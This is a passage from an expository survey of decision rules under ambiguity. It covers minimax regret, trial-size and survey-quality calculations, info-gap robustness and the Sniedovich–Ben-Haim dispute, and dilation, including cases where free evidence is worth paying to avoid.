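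The need to randomize extends beyond this example. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies a large class of problems in which even unlimited data would leave the better treatment unknown. In these problems, maximin often selects rules that ignore the data, and every rule that minimizes the largest regret randomizes after at least some results.

Minimax regret can also lead people to ignore data. Manski cites the economist Jörg Stoye's proof of this for trials in which patients differ on a continuous scale, such as age, and the analyst assumes nothing about how the treatment's effect varies along that scale. A large enough possible loss also makes the rule almost as cautious as maximin. If a hazard caused a loss of 900 instead of 90, with p still anywhere from 0 to 1, the forecast would be worth only about 0.4.

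### How large a trial should be

Researchers can use the rule to plan studies when they can't agree on a prior, because it doesn't need one. They usually set the size of a medical trial with a power calculation. They limit the chance of wrongly declaring a difference to 5%, then recruit enough patients to keep the chance of missing a difference of a stated size to between 10% and 20%. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, object that this treats the two errors unequally, although patients lose equally from either error when the treatments differ by the same amount.

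They propose to make a trial large enough for nearly optimal treatment. A rule for choosing between treatments is ε-optimal if its average result is within ε of the better treatment's in every possible state, which means that its largest regret is at most ε. Suppose that outcomes lie between u_low and u_high, and that doctors adopt whichever treatment did better in the trial. With two treatments, it is enough to have

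n ≥ (1 / 2e) × [ (u_high − u_low) / ε ]²

patients in each arm, where e is about 2.718. If the outcome is simply success or failure, the range is 1.

Manski and Tetenov suggest setting ε to the smallest clinically important difference, which researchers already have to specify for a power calculation. One article put this difference at 5 percentage points for a skin ointment meant to prevent infection. With two treatments, the formula then requires 74 patients per arm. A standard power calculation for the same difference, with success rates near 50% and an 80% chance of detecting it, requires about 1,600 per arm. The formula requires 295 patients per arm for three treatments and 555 for four.

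The formula overstates the required sample size because it relies on a general bound. For ε = 0.01 it gives 1,840 patients per arm, but Manski and Tetenov's exact calculations show that 145 are enough. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) compares two ways of using a trial of that size.

| Rule after the trial | Largest regret | Difference between treatments at that point | Chance of choosing the worse treatment |
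|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the treatment that did better | 0.01 | about 0.03 | about 35% |
| Adopt the new treatment only if a standard test favours it | 0.05 | about 0.08 | about 60% |

The first rule often errs when the treatments are similar, but those errors do patients little harm. The test guards so strongly against adopting a useless treatment that it often rejects one that would help eight more patients in every hundred.

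The difference can be large. A melanoma trial used a power calculation to assign 971 patients to have lymph nodes removed and 968 to observation. Under the near-optimality standard, with side effects taken into account, 244 in each group would have been enough. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) repeats the case for smaller trials and argues that researchers concerned with patient care should choose ε.

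But near-optimality doesn't weigh a trial's benefits against its drawbacks. *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) does so for "test-and-roll" experiments, in which a firm or health service tests two treatments on part of a fixed population and gives the apparent winner to everyone else. A larger test makes the final choice more reliable but gives more people the worse treatment in the meantime. If the treatment's effect could be arbitrarily large, so could the regret from a test of any size, and minimizing the largest regret then gives no guidance on how large the test should be. If the effect has a known limit, the method does recommend a size, but that size depends heavily on the limit.

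Minimizing regret requires limits on the possible outcomes, which weakens the claim that the method works without a prior. Manski and Tetenov avoid the problem because they study success rates, which can't go below 0% or above 100%. A researcher studying profits or disaster losses has to supply a limit, and it may be as hard to defend as a prior.

Other recent work extends the approach to more complicated designs. *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection* (2024) divides a fixed number of trial places among groups that may need different treatments, and *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) covers trials that compare several treatments at once.

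### More data or better data

A larger study doesn't reduce errors that don't depend on sample size. Dominitz and Manski (2017), in *More Data or Better Data?*, consider an agency with a fixed budget for estimating a population average, such as the share of people who support a policy. A cheap survey costs c₁ per answer but gets answers from only a fraction r of the people it approaches. A careful survey costs c₂ per answer and gets an answer from everyone. The agency knows nothing about the people who don't respond.

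Regret here is the mean squared error of the estimate. For outcomes between 0 and 1 and simple estimates, the largest regret is

- ¼ [ r² / N₁ + (1 − r)² ] for the cheap survey with N₁ answers
- ¼ × 1 / N₂ for the careful survey with N₂ answers.

More answers shrink every term except (1 − r)², which reflects the missing people. The careful survey is therefore better once the budget exceeds

(c₂ − r²c₁) / (1 − r)².

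Suppose the cheap survey has an 80% response rate and costs $10 per answer, while the careful one costs $50 per answer. The threshold is then $1,090, which buys 109 cheap answers or about 22 careful ones. A budget of $10,000 buys 1,000 cheap answers or 200 careful ones, but the cheap survey's typical error could be as large as 10 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the careful one. If the cheap survey's response rate were 95%, the threshold would rise to $16,390.

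In an article also called *More data or better data*, Dominitz and Manski (2018) conclude that long before a sample reaches the thousands, improving data quality can become a better investment than enlarging the sample. They doubt that questioning more people would, by itself, have noticeably improved forecasts of the Brexit vote or Trump's election. In 1954, the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey reached a similar conclusion about Alfred Kinsey's study of male sexual behaviour. They thought that persuading one person who had refused an interview was worth much more time and money than interviewing someone new.

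The result depends on assuming nothing about the missing people. In the worst case, all of them support the policy or all of them oppose it, which is rarely plausible. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* notes that Cochran later thought worst-case errors calculated this way were too large to be useful. If there is good reason to limit how different the missing people can be, the cheap survey stays competitive at larger budgets. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (Harding, Singh and Kandasamy, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a researcher with a fixed budget draws on several sources that differ in cost.

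### The objection from irrelevant options

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised an objection in 1954 that he considered "very serious". Adding an option that nobody would choose can reverse the rule's choice among the other options, because the added option may still be the best one in some state, which changes the hindsight benchmark.

The agency's decision to buy the forecast can change in this way. Suppose p again lies between 0.02 and 0.30, randomizing isn't allowed, and the forecast costs 3. The largest regret from buying and following it is 6.1 + 3 = 9.1, which is less than the 9.8 for restricting, so the agency buys. Suppose the agency could also build expensive defences, with a payoff of +20 if the technology is hazardous and −100 if it is harmless. The expected payoff of building them is at most −64 for every p in the range, so the agency would never choose this option. But adding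 it raises the best payoff in the hazardous state from 0 to 20.

| | Largest regret without the defence option | Largest regret with the defence option |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 9.8 | 13 |
| Follow the forecast, if free | 6.1 | 12.1 |
| Follow the forecast, at a price of 3 | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| Value of the forecast | 3.7 | 0.9 |

The agency no longer buys the forecast, although it has learned nothing new about the technology or the forecast. The added option raises regret most at high values of p, so the worst case for restricting moves from p = 0.02 to p = 0.30, where the forecast adds little.

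Manski replies that this kind of consistency has no value in itself, and that breaking it matters only if it makes the decision-maker worse off. If only one option minimizes maximum regret, that option is never dominated, meaning that no alternative is at least as good in every state and better in some. Manski also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that such axioms can't be judged apart from the context of the decision.

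The reply shows that the agency isn't making a clear mistake in either case, since buying the forecast at a price of 3 is worthwhile for some values of p in the range and not for others. The reply is less reassuring for a public body that has to justify its research budget, because someone who wanted the forecast cancelled could succeed by adding a hopeless option to the list. An agency that uses minimax regret therefore has to defend its list of options as carefully as its range of probabilities.

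## Info-gap theory: information as added robustness

Γ-maximin and minimax regret both need a range for p, and changing the endpoints of that range can change their recommendations. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for cases where nobody can say how wrong an estimate might be.

*Info-Gap Economics* (Ben-Haim, 2008) gives an example of an estimate that became badly outdated. Between 1961 and 1967, each extra percentage point of US unemployment was associated with about 0.87 points less inflation. Between 1980 and 1983, it was associated with 3.34 points less. An economist in 1967 could have suspected that the first figure would change, but would have struggled to limit how much. Info-gap theory began in engineering, and researchers have since used it to protect endangered species, set monetary policy, choose sample sizes and plan inspections of shipping containers.

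### Robustness and opportuneness

An info-gap analysis starts from a best estimate, here written p̃. Around it the analyst places a family of nested sets, each allowing a larger error h than the one before:

U(h) = { p : |p − p̃| ≤ h and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1 }.

At h = 0 the set contains only the estimate. The analyst doesn't claim to know how large h must be for the set to include the truth. A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, but Ben-Haim points out that this limit comes from the definition of probability, not from knowledge of the event.

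The decision-maker also needs a requirement r, the lowest acceptable payoff. It may come from outside, as when a regulator insists that a system have less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of aim "satisficing", as opposed to maximizing. The robustness of an option a is the largest error at which it is still certain to meet the requirement:

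ĥ(a, r) = max { h : E_p[payoff of a] ≥ r for every p in U(h) }.

Suppose the agency's estimate is 0.05. If p could be higher by up to h, the expected payoff is at least 5 − 100h if the agency proceeds and at least 7.65 − 27h if it follows the forecast. For a required payoff r, the robustness of these options is therefore (5 − r)/100 and (7.65 − r)/27, respectively. When r is 0, proceeding tolerates an error of 0.05 and following the forecast tolerates 0.28.

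Plotting robustness against the requirement gives a robustness curve, which slopes downwards because a more demanding requirement leaves less room for error. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, emphasizes that the curve reaches zero at the payoff the estimate predicts. An agency that needs the full 5 it expects from proceeding has no margin, since any rise in p would leave it short.

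Errors can also be favourable. Opportuneness is the smallest error at which an option could reach some hoped-for payoff w:

β(a, w) = min { h : E_p[payoff of a] ≥ w for at least one p in U(h) }.

A low β is better here, because it means that a little luck would be enough. For proceeding, β is (w − 5)/100, so its opportuneness curve starts at a payoff of 5 and rises as the mirror image of its robustness curve. Ben-Haim (2001), in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, expects most people to choose by robustness and use opportuneness to fine-tune the choice.

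The forecast can improve both. For a payoff of 8 to be possible, the estimate must be too high by at least 0.03 if the agency proceeds, but by only 0.013 if it follows the forecast. For a payoff of 9, the error must be at least 0.04 if the agency proceeds and 0.05 if it follows the forecast. Following the forecast cannot yield more than 9, because the forecast would raise some false alarms even if p were zero.

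### The robustness that information adds

In info-gap theory, the value of information is how much it raises the highest robustness available at a given requirement. The figures below use the estimate of 0.05.

| Required payoff | Proceed | Restrict | Follow the forecast | Added by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Any error | 0.28 | Nothing |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
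| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The first row shows a difficulty for the theory, which is that the value of information can depend on whether the requirement is "at least zero" or "more than zero". An agency that only needs to avoid an expected loss can restrict, which meets the requirement whatever p is, so the forecast adds no robustness. If the agency needs a positive payoff, however small, restricting no longer meets the requirement, and the forecast adds as much as 0.23.

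The table gives robustness, not money, so it doesn't directly show how much the forecast is worth. One way to find out is to raise the price until buying the forecast is no more robust than proceeding without it. With a requirement of 2, proceeding meets the requirement as long as p is at most 0.08, and buying the forecast at a price c meets it as long as 9 − 27p − c is at least 2. The two limits on p coincide at c = 4.84, which is also the ordinary EVSI at p = 0.08. An agency that maximized its expected payoff at a best guess of 0.05 would pay at most 2.65. The agency that wants robustness will pay more because it values the forecast at p = 0.08, beyond which proceeding fails the requirement, instead of at its best guess.

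Which of two options is more robust can depend on the required payoff. If the estimate of p is 0.01, the expected payoff is 9 from proceeding and 8.73 from following the forecast. The forecast has no value in an ordinary expected-payoff calculation, since the estimate is below 1/73. But the two robustness curves cross at a payoff of about 8.6. If the required payoff is 8.8, proceeding tolerates an error of 0.002 in the estimate, while following the forecast fails even if the estimate is right. If it is 5, proceeding tolerates an error of 0.04 and following the forecast tolerates 0.14.

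In *Info-Gap Economics*, Ben-Haim proves for a class of linear models that two curves cross when the option that looks better on the estimate is also more sensitive to error. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, applies the same reasoning to new technologies, which often promise more than the old ones but are less well understood. The decision to adopt one depends on whether the old technology is good enough. In the agency's case the crossing matters little in practice, because above it proceeding tolerates an error of less than 0.4 percentage points, and few people would trust a hazard estimate to be that accurate.

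Information can also add robustness by ruling out some kinds of error. Ben-Haim's lecture notes give the example of a beam of length L, supported at both ends, that fails if the bending moment exceeds M. Suppose the expected load is zero and the engineer knows only that the load at each point differs from that by at most h. The robustness is then 8M/L². If the engineer learns that the load varies in waves, with at least n half-waves along the beam, the robustness is about n²π²M/L². That is 1.2 times as much for n = 1 and almost five times as much for n = 2, because loads that push in opposite directions partly cancel.

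The comparison is only rough, because h is the largest error at any point on the beam in the first case and the combined size of the waves in the second. Part of the gain may therefore come from the change in what h measures. The forecast example does not have this problem, because h measures an error in p both with and without the forecast.

### Evidence that increases uncertainty

Ben-Haim (2024), in *Evidence and uncertainty*, considers true evidence that leaves people less certain than before. Fever in a patient with acute leukaemia usually comes from an infection. If tests find none, the doctors know more about the patient but are less sure of the cause. Such evidence is valuable because it exposes a mistake. (It differs from dilation, in which an event's probability range widens whatever the new evidence turns out to be.)

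To study this, Ben-Haim changes the meaning of opportuneness. An unexpectedly bad result counts as an opportunity because it shows that the estimate was wrong. Opportuneness is then the smallest error in the estimate at which the result could be as low as some informative level.

The example is a budget divided among five categories, which could be five endangered species that each receive some land. The estimated benefits per unit are 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and the basic plan allocates those same amounts, 6 units in all. If Dᵢ is the amount allocated to category i and the errors in the five estimates form a sphere of radius h, the robustness at a required benefit C is

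(predicted benefit − C) / √(Σ Dᵢ²),

or zero if this is negative. Ben-Haim compares the basic plan with one that is 20% smaller and one that is 20% larger.

| Units allocated | Predicted benefit | Smallest error at which the benefit could be 6 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 5.84 | 0 |
| 6.0 | 7.30 | 0.48 |
| 7.2 | 8.76 | 0.85 |

Someone who needs a benefit of 6 prefers the largest plan because its value in the last column is the highest, while someone who would learn from a benefit as low as 6 prefers the smallest plan because its value is the lowest. Ben-Haim suggests that a manager satisfied with a robustness of about 0.5 could choose the middle plan, giving up some safety for a better chance of an informative surprise.

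The general proposition is that one decision is more robust than another at a given level exactly when it is less opportune at that level. The proof is short because both measures come from the same curve, which gives the lowest possible result at each size of error. The same conflict arises in choosing evidence. A study that raises the estimated benefits, or shows that the possible errors are smaller than people thought, increases robustness but makes an informative surprise less likely. Ben-Haim concludes that no piece of evidence can improve both measures and that the decision-maker must balance them.

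This follows so directly from the definitions that it reveals little about evidence. The two measures are the same number, which the first person wants to be high and the second wants to be low. Ben-Haim agrees that the two measures need not conflict under the usual definition of opportuneness, which is based on unexpectedly good results. Under that definition, the forecast improved both measures for a hoped-for payoff of 8.

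The proposition is also hard to use when choosing a study. Nobody knows beforehand whether a study will raise or lower an estimate, so the agency can't select one by the direction of its result. And a bad surprise is useful only if someone can act on it. Ordinary value-of-information analysis counts that benefit through the better choices people make afterwards. Ben-Haim's measure includes no later choice, so it can't show how much robustness a surprise is worth. The more modest practical lesson is that a body that commissions only studies likely to confirm its estimate may never find out that the estimate is wrong.

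### The dispute over maximin

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher at the University of Melbourne, has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006. Ben-Haim had presented the theory as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), Sniedovich proves that the theory is a special case of Wald's maximin.

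The proof treats the choice as a game. The decision-maker picks an option and an error size h, and an opponent called Nature then picks a p from U(h). The decision-maker scores h if the option meets the requirement at that p, and 0 if it doesn't. Nature will make the option fail if it can, so the best guaranteed score for each option is the largest h at which it can't fail. This largest h is the option's robustness, so the maximin choice is the most robust option.

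Ben-Haim (2010) says that the two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose the agency needs an expected payoff of at least 2, estimates p at 0.05, and the forecast costs 3. Restricting never meets this requirement. Proceeding meets it if the error in the estimate is at most 0.03, and buying the forecast meets it if the error is at most 0.098, so info-gap theory recommends buying. If the agency also knows that p could be as high as 0.30, Γ-maximin recommends restricting, because buying the forecast could then have an expected payoff of −2.1.

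Ben-Haim concedes that an observer can always describe the info-gap choice as maximin by attributing a suitable belief to the agency. Here, the observer would suppose the agency thinks p is at most 0.148. But an agency that believes p could be 0.30 can't adopt a different belief just because it makes the worst case acceptable.

These positions are compatible because Sniedovich's proof applies maximin to the margin of error, while Ben-Haim's comparison applies it to the payoff. In *Review 2-2022*, Sniedovich (2022) still objects that Ben-Haim misunderstands what counts as a maximin model. Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, and his proof refutes the claim that info-gap theory is radically different. But info-gap theory and Γ-maximin still give different advice on whether to buy the forecast, because info-gap theory starts from a required payoff. Under info-gap theory, an agency that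 must earn 2 will accept a possible expected loss for a chance of earning it, even though a safe option is available. That is sensible if falling short of 2 would be a disaster, but reckless if 2 is only a target.

### The dispute over the estimate

Sniedovich's more serious objection is that robustness depends only on what happens near the estimate. The calculation expands the set around p̃ until the option first fails. A second theorem in the 2007 paper shows that the robustness is the same however far the possible values extend beyond that point. Scientists in other fields call this measure the radius of stability and use it for small disturbances to a known value.

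An example with two investments shows how much the estimate can matter. The investor needs a return of 10 per unit invested. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust plan puts 60% of the money in the first investment and has a robustness of about 7.2. If both estimates are 20, the most robust plan is an even split, with a robustness of about 14.1. Sniedovich asks why anyone should prefer the 60% plan to the even split if the estimates are little better than guesses. If the estimates are reliable, the uncertainty isn't severe, and if they are poor, the truth is no more likely to lie near them than elsewhere. Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* calls the method "voodoo" for turning a wild guess into a supposedly reliable decision.

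One of Ben-Haim's two replies in 2010 was that the theory isn't local, because the family of sets usually grows without limit and nobody assumes that the estimate is right. This doesn't meet the objection, because the larger sets have no effect on an option's robustness once the option has failed in a smaller one.

The stronger reply is that, under certain conditions, the more robust option is also at least as likely to meet the requirement, whatever the true probabilities are. *Info-Gap Economics* proves this for problems with a single uncertain number, where the payoff always moves in one direction as that number rises. The agency's problem is of this type, since the payoffs from proceeding and from following the forecast both fall as p rises. With a requirement of 2 and a price of 3, proceeding succeeds if p is at most 0.08, and buying the forecast succeeds if p is at most 0.148. Buying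 therefore succeeds whenever proceeding does, regardless of the estimate.

The guarantee disappears if the options fail in opposite directions. Suppose one option meets the requirement when p is below 0.12 and another meets it when p is above 0.01. Around an estimate of 0.05, the first has a robustness of 0.07 and the second only 0.04. Yet if p lies between 0.02 and 0.30, the second always succeeds and the first may not. An analyst who knew that range could limit the sets to it, but the theory is meant for people who don't know the range. With several uncertain quantities, Ben-Haim's result for linear models also requires the error model to reflect how much each option's result really varies, which is hard to check when the uncertainty is severe.

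In 2012 *Risk Analysis* published consecutive papers by Sniedovich and Ben-Haim. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, called it incautious to use the radius of stability against severe uncertainty. Ben-Haim argued that people have to act on imperfect models anyway, and that robust choices are often good bets. These points are compatible, since a robust choice can be a good bet in problems like the agency's and a poor one elsewhere.

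For a choice that depends on one probability, the agency can avoid relying on the estimate by reporting the highest p at which each plan is good enough. It still has to decide whether 0.148 is high enough to justify buying the forecast. Ben-Haim regards how much robustness is enough as a value judgment. But it is partly a judgment about how likely p is to exceed 0.148, and the theory provides no way to assess that likelihood.

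## Can free information make a decision worse?

By Good's theorem, free information can't lower the expected payoff of someone with a single prior who updates by Bayes' rule. The guarantee can fail for someone with a credal set. The usual cause is dilation, in which an event's probability range widens whatever the evidence turns out to be.

### How dilation works

Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, use an example from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. Nobody knows much about an event G, whose probability g could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone tosses a fair coin, independent of G. Let E be the event that the coin lands heads and G occurs, or that it lands tails and G doesn't occur. The probability of E is ½g + ½(1 − g), which is exactly 0.5 whatever g is.

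If the coin lands heads, E occurs only if G does, and if it lands tails, E occurs only if G doesn't. Either way, the probability of E is now between 0.1 and 0.9. A person who learns how the coin landed therefore goes from a precise probability to a very imprecise one, and they could have predicted this before the toss.

In general, a set of possible results dilates an event E if, for every result H in the set,

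lowest P(E | H) < lowest P(E) ≤ highest P(E) < highest P(E | H).

An alarm from the agency's forecast widens the probability range for a hazard from 0.02–0.30 to 0.14–0.77, but this isn't dilation, because silence narrows the range and the range after an alarm doesn't contain the original one. An alarm makes a hazard more probable under every prior, whereas heads makes E more probable under some priors and less probable under others.

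Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman proved in 1993 that dilation always involves this kind of disagreement. Pedersen and Wheeler set out the reasoning in *Demystifying Dilation*. Suppose dilation occurs, and let P be a prior that gives E its lowest probability after the result H. That probability is below every prior probability of E in the set, including P's own, so H lowers the probability of E under P. By the same reasoning, H raises the probability of E under any prior that gives E its highest probability after H. If the credal set is convex and includes its boundary, it must also contain a prior under which E and H are independent. In Seidenfeld's example, that is the prior with g = 0.5.

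These conditions are necessary but don't guarantee dilation. Seidenfeld and Wasserman also showed that dilation must occur if every result H lowers the probability of E under some prior that gives E its lowest initial probability, and raises it under some prior that gives E its highest. Pedersen and Wheeler looked for a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Theirs requires H to change the probability of E in the same direction under all priors that put E's probability after H near its lowest value, and likewise for all those that put it near its highest. In *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance* (2019), they later gave an extreme counterexample to a characterization of this type, along with a minor repair.

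The agency's forecast can't dilate the probability of a hazard, because an alarm is evidence of a hazard under every prior in the set, but a test whose meaning is disputed could. Suppose the agency knew that the probability of a hazard, p, was exactly 0.08, and that half of all such technologies leave a certain chemical trace. Scientists disagree about whether the trace is a sign of danger or of safety. If the probability of a hazard is x with the trace, it must be 0.16 − x without it, because the two must average 0.08. If the evidence puts no further limit on x, testing for the trace changes p from 0.08 to a range of 0 to 0.16, whatever the result.

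*Divisive conditioning* (Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1997) shows that, in some models used to check how sensitive a Bayesian analysis is to its prior, dilation still appears as the amount of data grows without limit.

### Paying not to know

Losing precision does harm only if it changes what someone does. Bradley and Steele show how it can, using two urns, X and Y, that each hold ten marbles. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble comes from, and a person may bet that the marble is black. The bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

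Suppose first that the person knows X holds only black marbles and Y only white ones. If they don't learn which urn the coin picked, they should bet, for an expected payoff of 1. If they do learn, they will bet if it is X and refuse if it is Y, which raises the expected payoff to 1.5. If X held eight black marbles and Y two, learning the urn would still raise the expected payoff, but only to 1.1.

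Now suppose the person knows only that the urns hold ten black and ten white marbles between them. Before they learn which urn it is, the probability of black is still 0.5, because fewer black marbles in one urn means more in the other, so the bet is still worth 1. But X and Y could each hold anywhere from zero to ten black marbles. After learning which urn it is, the person's probability for black is anywhere from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected payoff is anywhere from −1 to 3.

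Someone using Γ-maximin will then refuse the bet, because refusing guarantees 0. They can foresee this before they learn the urn. If they don't learn it, they will take a bet worth 1, so they would pay any amount below 1 to stay ignorant.

The same thing would happen to the agency with the disputed test. Without the test, the agency would proceed, for an expected payoff of 2. After either finding, proceeding could have an expected payoff as low as −6, so an agency using Γ-maximin would restrict. It would therefore pay up to 2 to avoid a free test. An agency with a single value for x would never pay to avoid it. If that agency were sure that every hazardous technology leaves the trace, it would pay up to 3 to have the test.

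A set of priors can lead to a choice that none of its members would make alone. Bradley and Steele explain this by treating the set as a committee. Mrs. Black thinks that all the black marbles are in urn X, and Mr. White thinks they are all in urn Y. Each would want to learn which urn it is if they could then choose alone. Before the urn is named, both think the bet is worthwhile. But they know that the committee uses Γ-maximin and will refuse the bet once the urn is named, because one of them will expect to lose whichever urn it is. Both therefore vote to pay not to learn the urn.

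This reasoning assumes that people can predict their later choices but can't control them. Bradley and Steele compare such a person to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the sirens' song would make him jump overboard. They think planning around one's later choices is clearly better than ignoring them.

They add that Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld had reached similar findings in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), which contains a problem much like the urns. Pedersen and Wheeler use Seidenfeld's coin in another sequential problem. A person using Γ-maximin must choose between a certain loss of $0.50 and a bet that wins $1 if E occurs and loses $1 if it doesn't. Before the toss, the bet is worth $0, so they would take it. Once they learn how the coin landed, the bet's worst expected payoff is −$0.80, so they choose the certain loss. They would therefore pay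 up to $0.50 beforehand not to see the coin.

Other rules give different results in these two problems. In the table, the person applies the rule afresh after learning the urn or the toss.

| Rule | Urns | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Refuses the bet | Refuses the bet |
| Hurwicz rule | Refuses if h is above 0.75 | Refuses if h is above about 0.81 |
| Smooth model, equal weights on the two most extreme priors | Refuses if the coefficient in φ is above about 0.61 | Refuses if it is above about 2.2 |
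| Minimax regret | Takes the bet | Takes the bet |
| E-admissibility and maximality | Permit either | Permit either |

Anyone whose rule requires them to refuse the bet would have paid beforehand to avoid the information. A moderately cautious person using the Hurwicz rule or the smooth model takes the bet in both problems and is no worse off for having the information.

Under minimax regret, free information does no harm in these two problems, but it can in others. Suppose the probability of G is between 0.1 and 0.6, and a person may take or refuse a bet that wins $1 if E occurs and loses $0.80 if it doesn't. Without seeing the coin, they take the bet, and their largest expected regret is $0.40. If they see the coin, they refuse after heads and bet after tails, because each choice minimizes their largest expected regret at that point. But before they see the coin, the largest expected regret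 of this plan is $0.54, so they would rather not look, even for free.

### What permissive rules allow

Bradley and Steele present the difficulty as three claims that can't all be true:

- It is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence.
- It is rationally permissible to have imprecise probabilities.
- Every plausible rule for acting on imprecise probabilities sometimes allows people to pay to avoid free evidence.

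Their solution distinguishes what a decision rule permits from what it requires. They prove that under maximality, learning free evidence is always permissible. The rule may also permit paying to avoid the evidence, but it never requires this.

The proof has to value learning even when the rule permits more than one later choice. Bradley and Steele give each option a set of values under each prior, one for each combination of later choices the rule permits. An option loses to another only if, under every prior, its highest value is below the other's lowest.

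Mrs. Black, for example, expects 3 from betting on X and −1 from betting on Y. The rule permits her to bet or refuse in either case, so she thinks learning the urn could be worth 1.5, 1, 0 or −0.5. Paying a small amount δ to stay ignorant is worth 1 − δ, which lies between the highest and lowest of these values. Neither option therefore beats the other.

The general argument starts with any prior P in the credal set. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, the act that is then best under P is permissible, because no alternative can beat it under every prior. The person might therefore always choose the act that is best under P. By Good's theorem, the expected value under P of choosing this way is at least as high as that of choosing without the evidence. So the highest value of learning under P is never below the value of not learning, and the rule can't exclude learning. The same proof works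 for E-admissibility.

Bradley and Steele therefore replace their first claim with a weaker one, that avoiding free evidence should never be the only permissible choice. Maximality and E-admissibility satisfy this requirement, but Γ-maximin doesn't.

The weaker requirement still permits strange choices. In the urn problem, maximality permits paying any price below 1.5 to stay ignorant, because learning could be worth as little as −0.5 to Mrs. Black. Someone could therefore pay 1.4 for ignorance and then take a bet worth 1, for an expected payoff of −0.4 under every prior, when they could have guaranteed 0 by learning the urn and refusing the bet. Γ-maximin would never allow a price that high. Maximality allows it because the person can't be sure what they will do after learning, but they are unsure only because maximality rules out so few options.

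Bradley and Steele doubt that any plausible rule can do better. Expected utility theory ranks every pair of options, and under its independence axiom, attaching the same extra prospect to two options doesn't change their order. Bradley and Steele argue that a theory for imprecise probabilities has to give up either the complete ranking or independence.

Γ-maximin violates independence. If the coin has picked urn X, a person using this rule would rather refuse the bet than take it. But their preference reverses when both choices also include a bet on black if the coin picks Y. Refusing on X and betting on Y has a worst-case expected payoff of −0.5, while betting on both is worth 1. Because they would refuse the bet after learning that the urn is X, they will pay to stay ignorant and bet on both. E-admissibility and maximality instead leave some options unranked, so they never force anyone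 to pay.

Pedersen and Wheeler are more optimistic about adding a tie-breaking rule to E-admissibility. When several options are permissible, the person could choose the one that is best under the least informative distribution in the set. After Seidenfeld's coin toss, that distribution gives E a probability of 0.5, so the person takes the bet and has no reason to avoid seeing the coin. Pedersen and Wheeler hold that a person who uses both rules always respects the value of free information.

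The combination works for the coin because the person acts on the same prior, g = 0.5, before and after the toss. But after new evidence, the least informative distribution can come from a different prior. In the agency's usual range, the value of p closest to an even chance is 0.30. After an alarm, the range includes a probability of exactly 0.5, but this comes from a prior of about 0.11. Good's theorem doesn't cover someone who switches priors, so the combination also seems to require sticking to one prior, which would mean acting on a single best guess.

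### What dilation says about imprecise probabilities

The philosopher Roger White treats dilation, the widening of a probability range after learning something, as a decisive objection to imprecise probabilities. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias, then truthfully announces whether they match. If the second coin's chance of heads is β, the fair coin's probability of heads becomes β after "match" and 1 − β after "no match". Since β could be almost anything, a listener's probability for the fair coin widens from exactly 50% to nearly the whole interval from 0 to 1. White asks how anyone could learn something about a fair coin from whether it matches a coin they know nothing about.

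James Joyce, another philosopher, replies that the announcement is highly relevant. Once the person knows that the coins match, the fair coin is heads exactly when the other coin is, so their ignorance about one applies to both. They were ignorant of β all along, but that ignorance affects their probability for the fair coin only after the announcement. Pedersen and Wheeler report that Joyce and Seidenfeld both accept the wider range.

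This reply is persuasive in the urn problem too. The person knows no less about the marbles after learning which urn it is. They also have reason not to adopt the wide range at once, even though they are sure to have it later. The ranges for X and Y are linked, because whatever makes black more probable in one urn makes it less probable in the other by the same amount, so every possible division of the marbles gives an average of exactly 0.5. Adopting the wide range early would mean ignoring what the person knows about the fair coin and the total number of marbles.

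Pedersen and Wheeler think White and Joyce are each half right. With a single prior, two events are independent exactly when learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. With a set of priors, learning about one event may leave the other's range of probabilities unchanged even though the two are dependent under some of the priors. Pedersen and Wheeler therefore propose a model in which the fair coin and the announcement are dependent, as Joyce says, but the announcement leaves the fair coin's probability at 0.5, as White wants.

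Pedersen and Wheeler support their claim with a betting argument. Suppose a player bets €1 on the fair coin in each of many rounds, and the bet counts only if the coins match. A player who tosses another fair coin to decide what to guess breaks even on average, whatever β is. They conclude that the announcement makes no practical difference to the bet. But the player's protection comes from the extra toss, as it does when someone tosses a coin to choose between red and black in Ellsberg's urn. A player who always guessed heads could lose heavily if β were low, which is hard to explain if the probability of heads after a match is 0.5. Their model also seems to require either that β is 0.5 or that the two tosses aren't independent, and nothing in the example supports either assumption.

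Their warning about badly built models is more useful. Dilation can come from a credal set that leaves out something the person knows. Suppose the agency had laboratory evidence that x is at least 0.09, so the trace is a sign of danger. Finding the trace would then raise p from 0.08 to between 0.09 and 0.16, and finding none would lower it to between 0 and 0.07. Neither range contains 0.08, so the test would no longer dilate the probability of a hazard.

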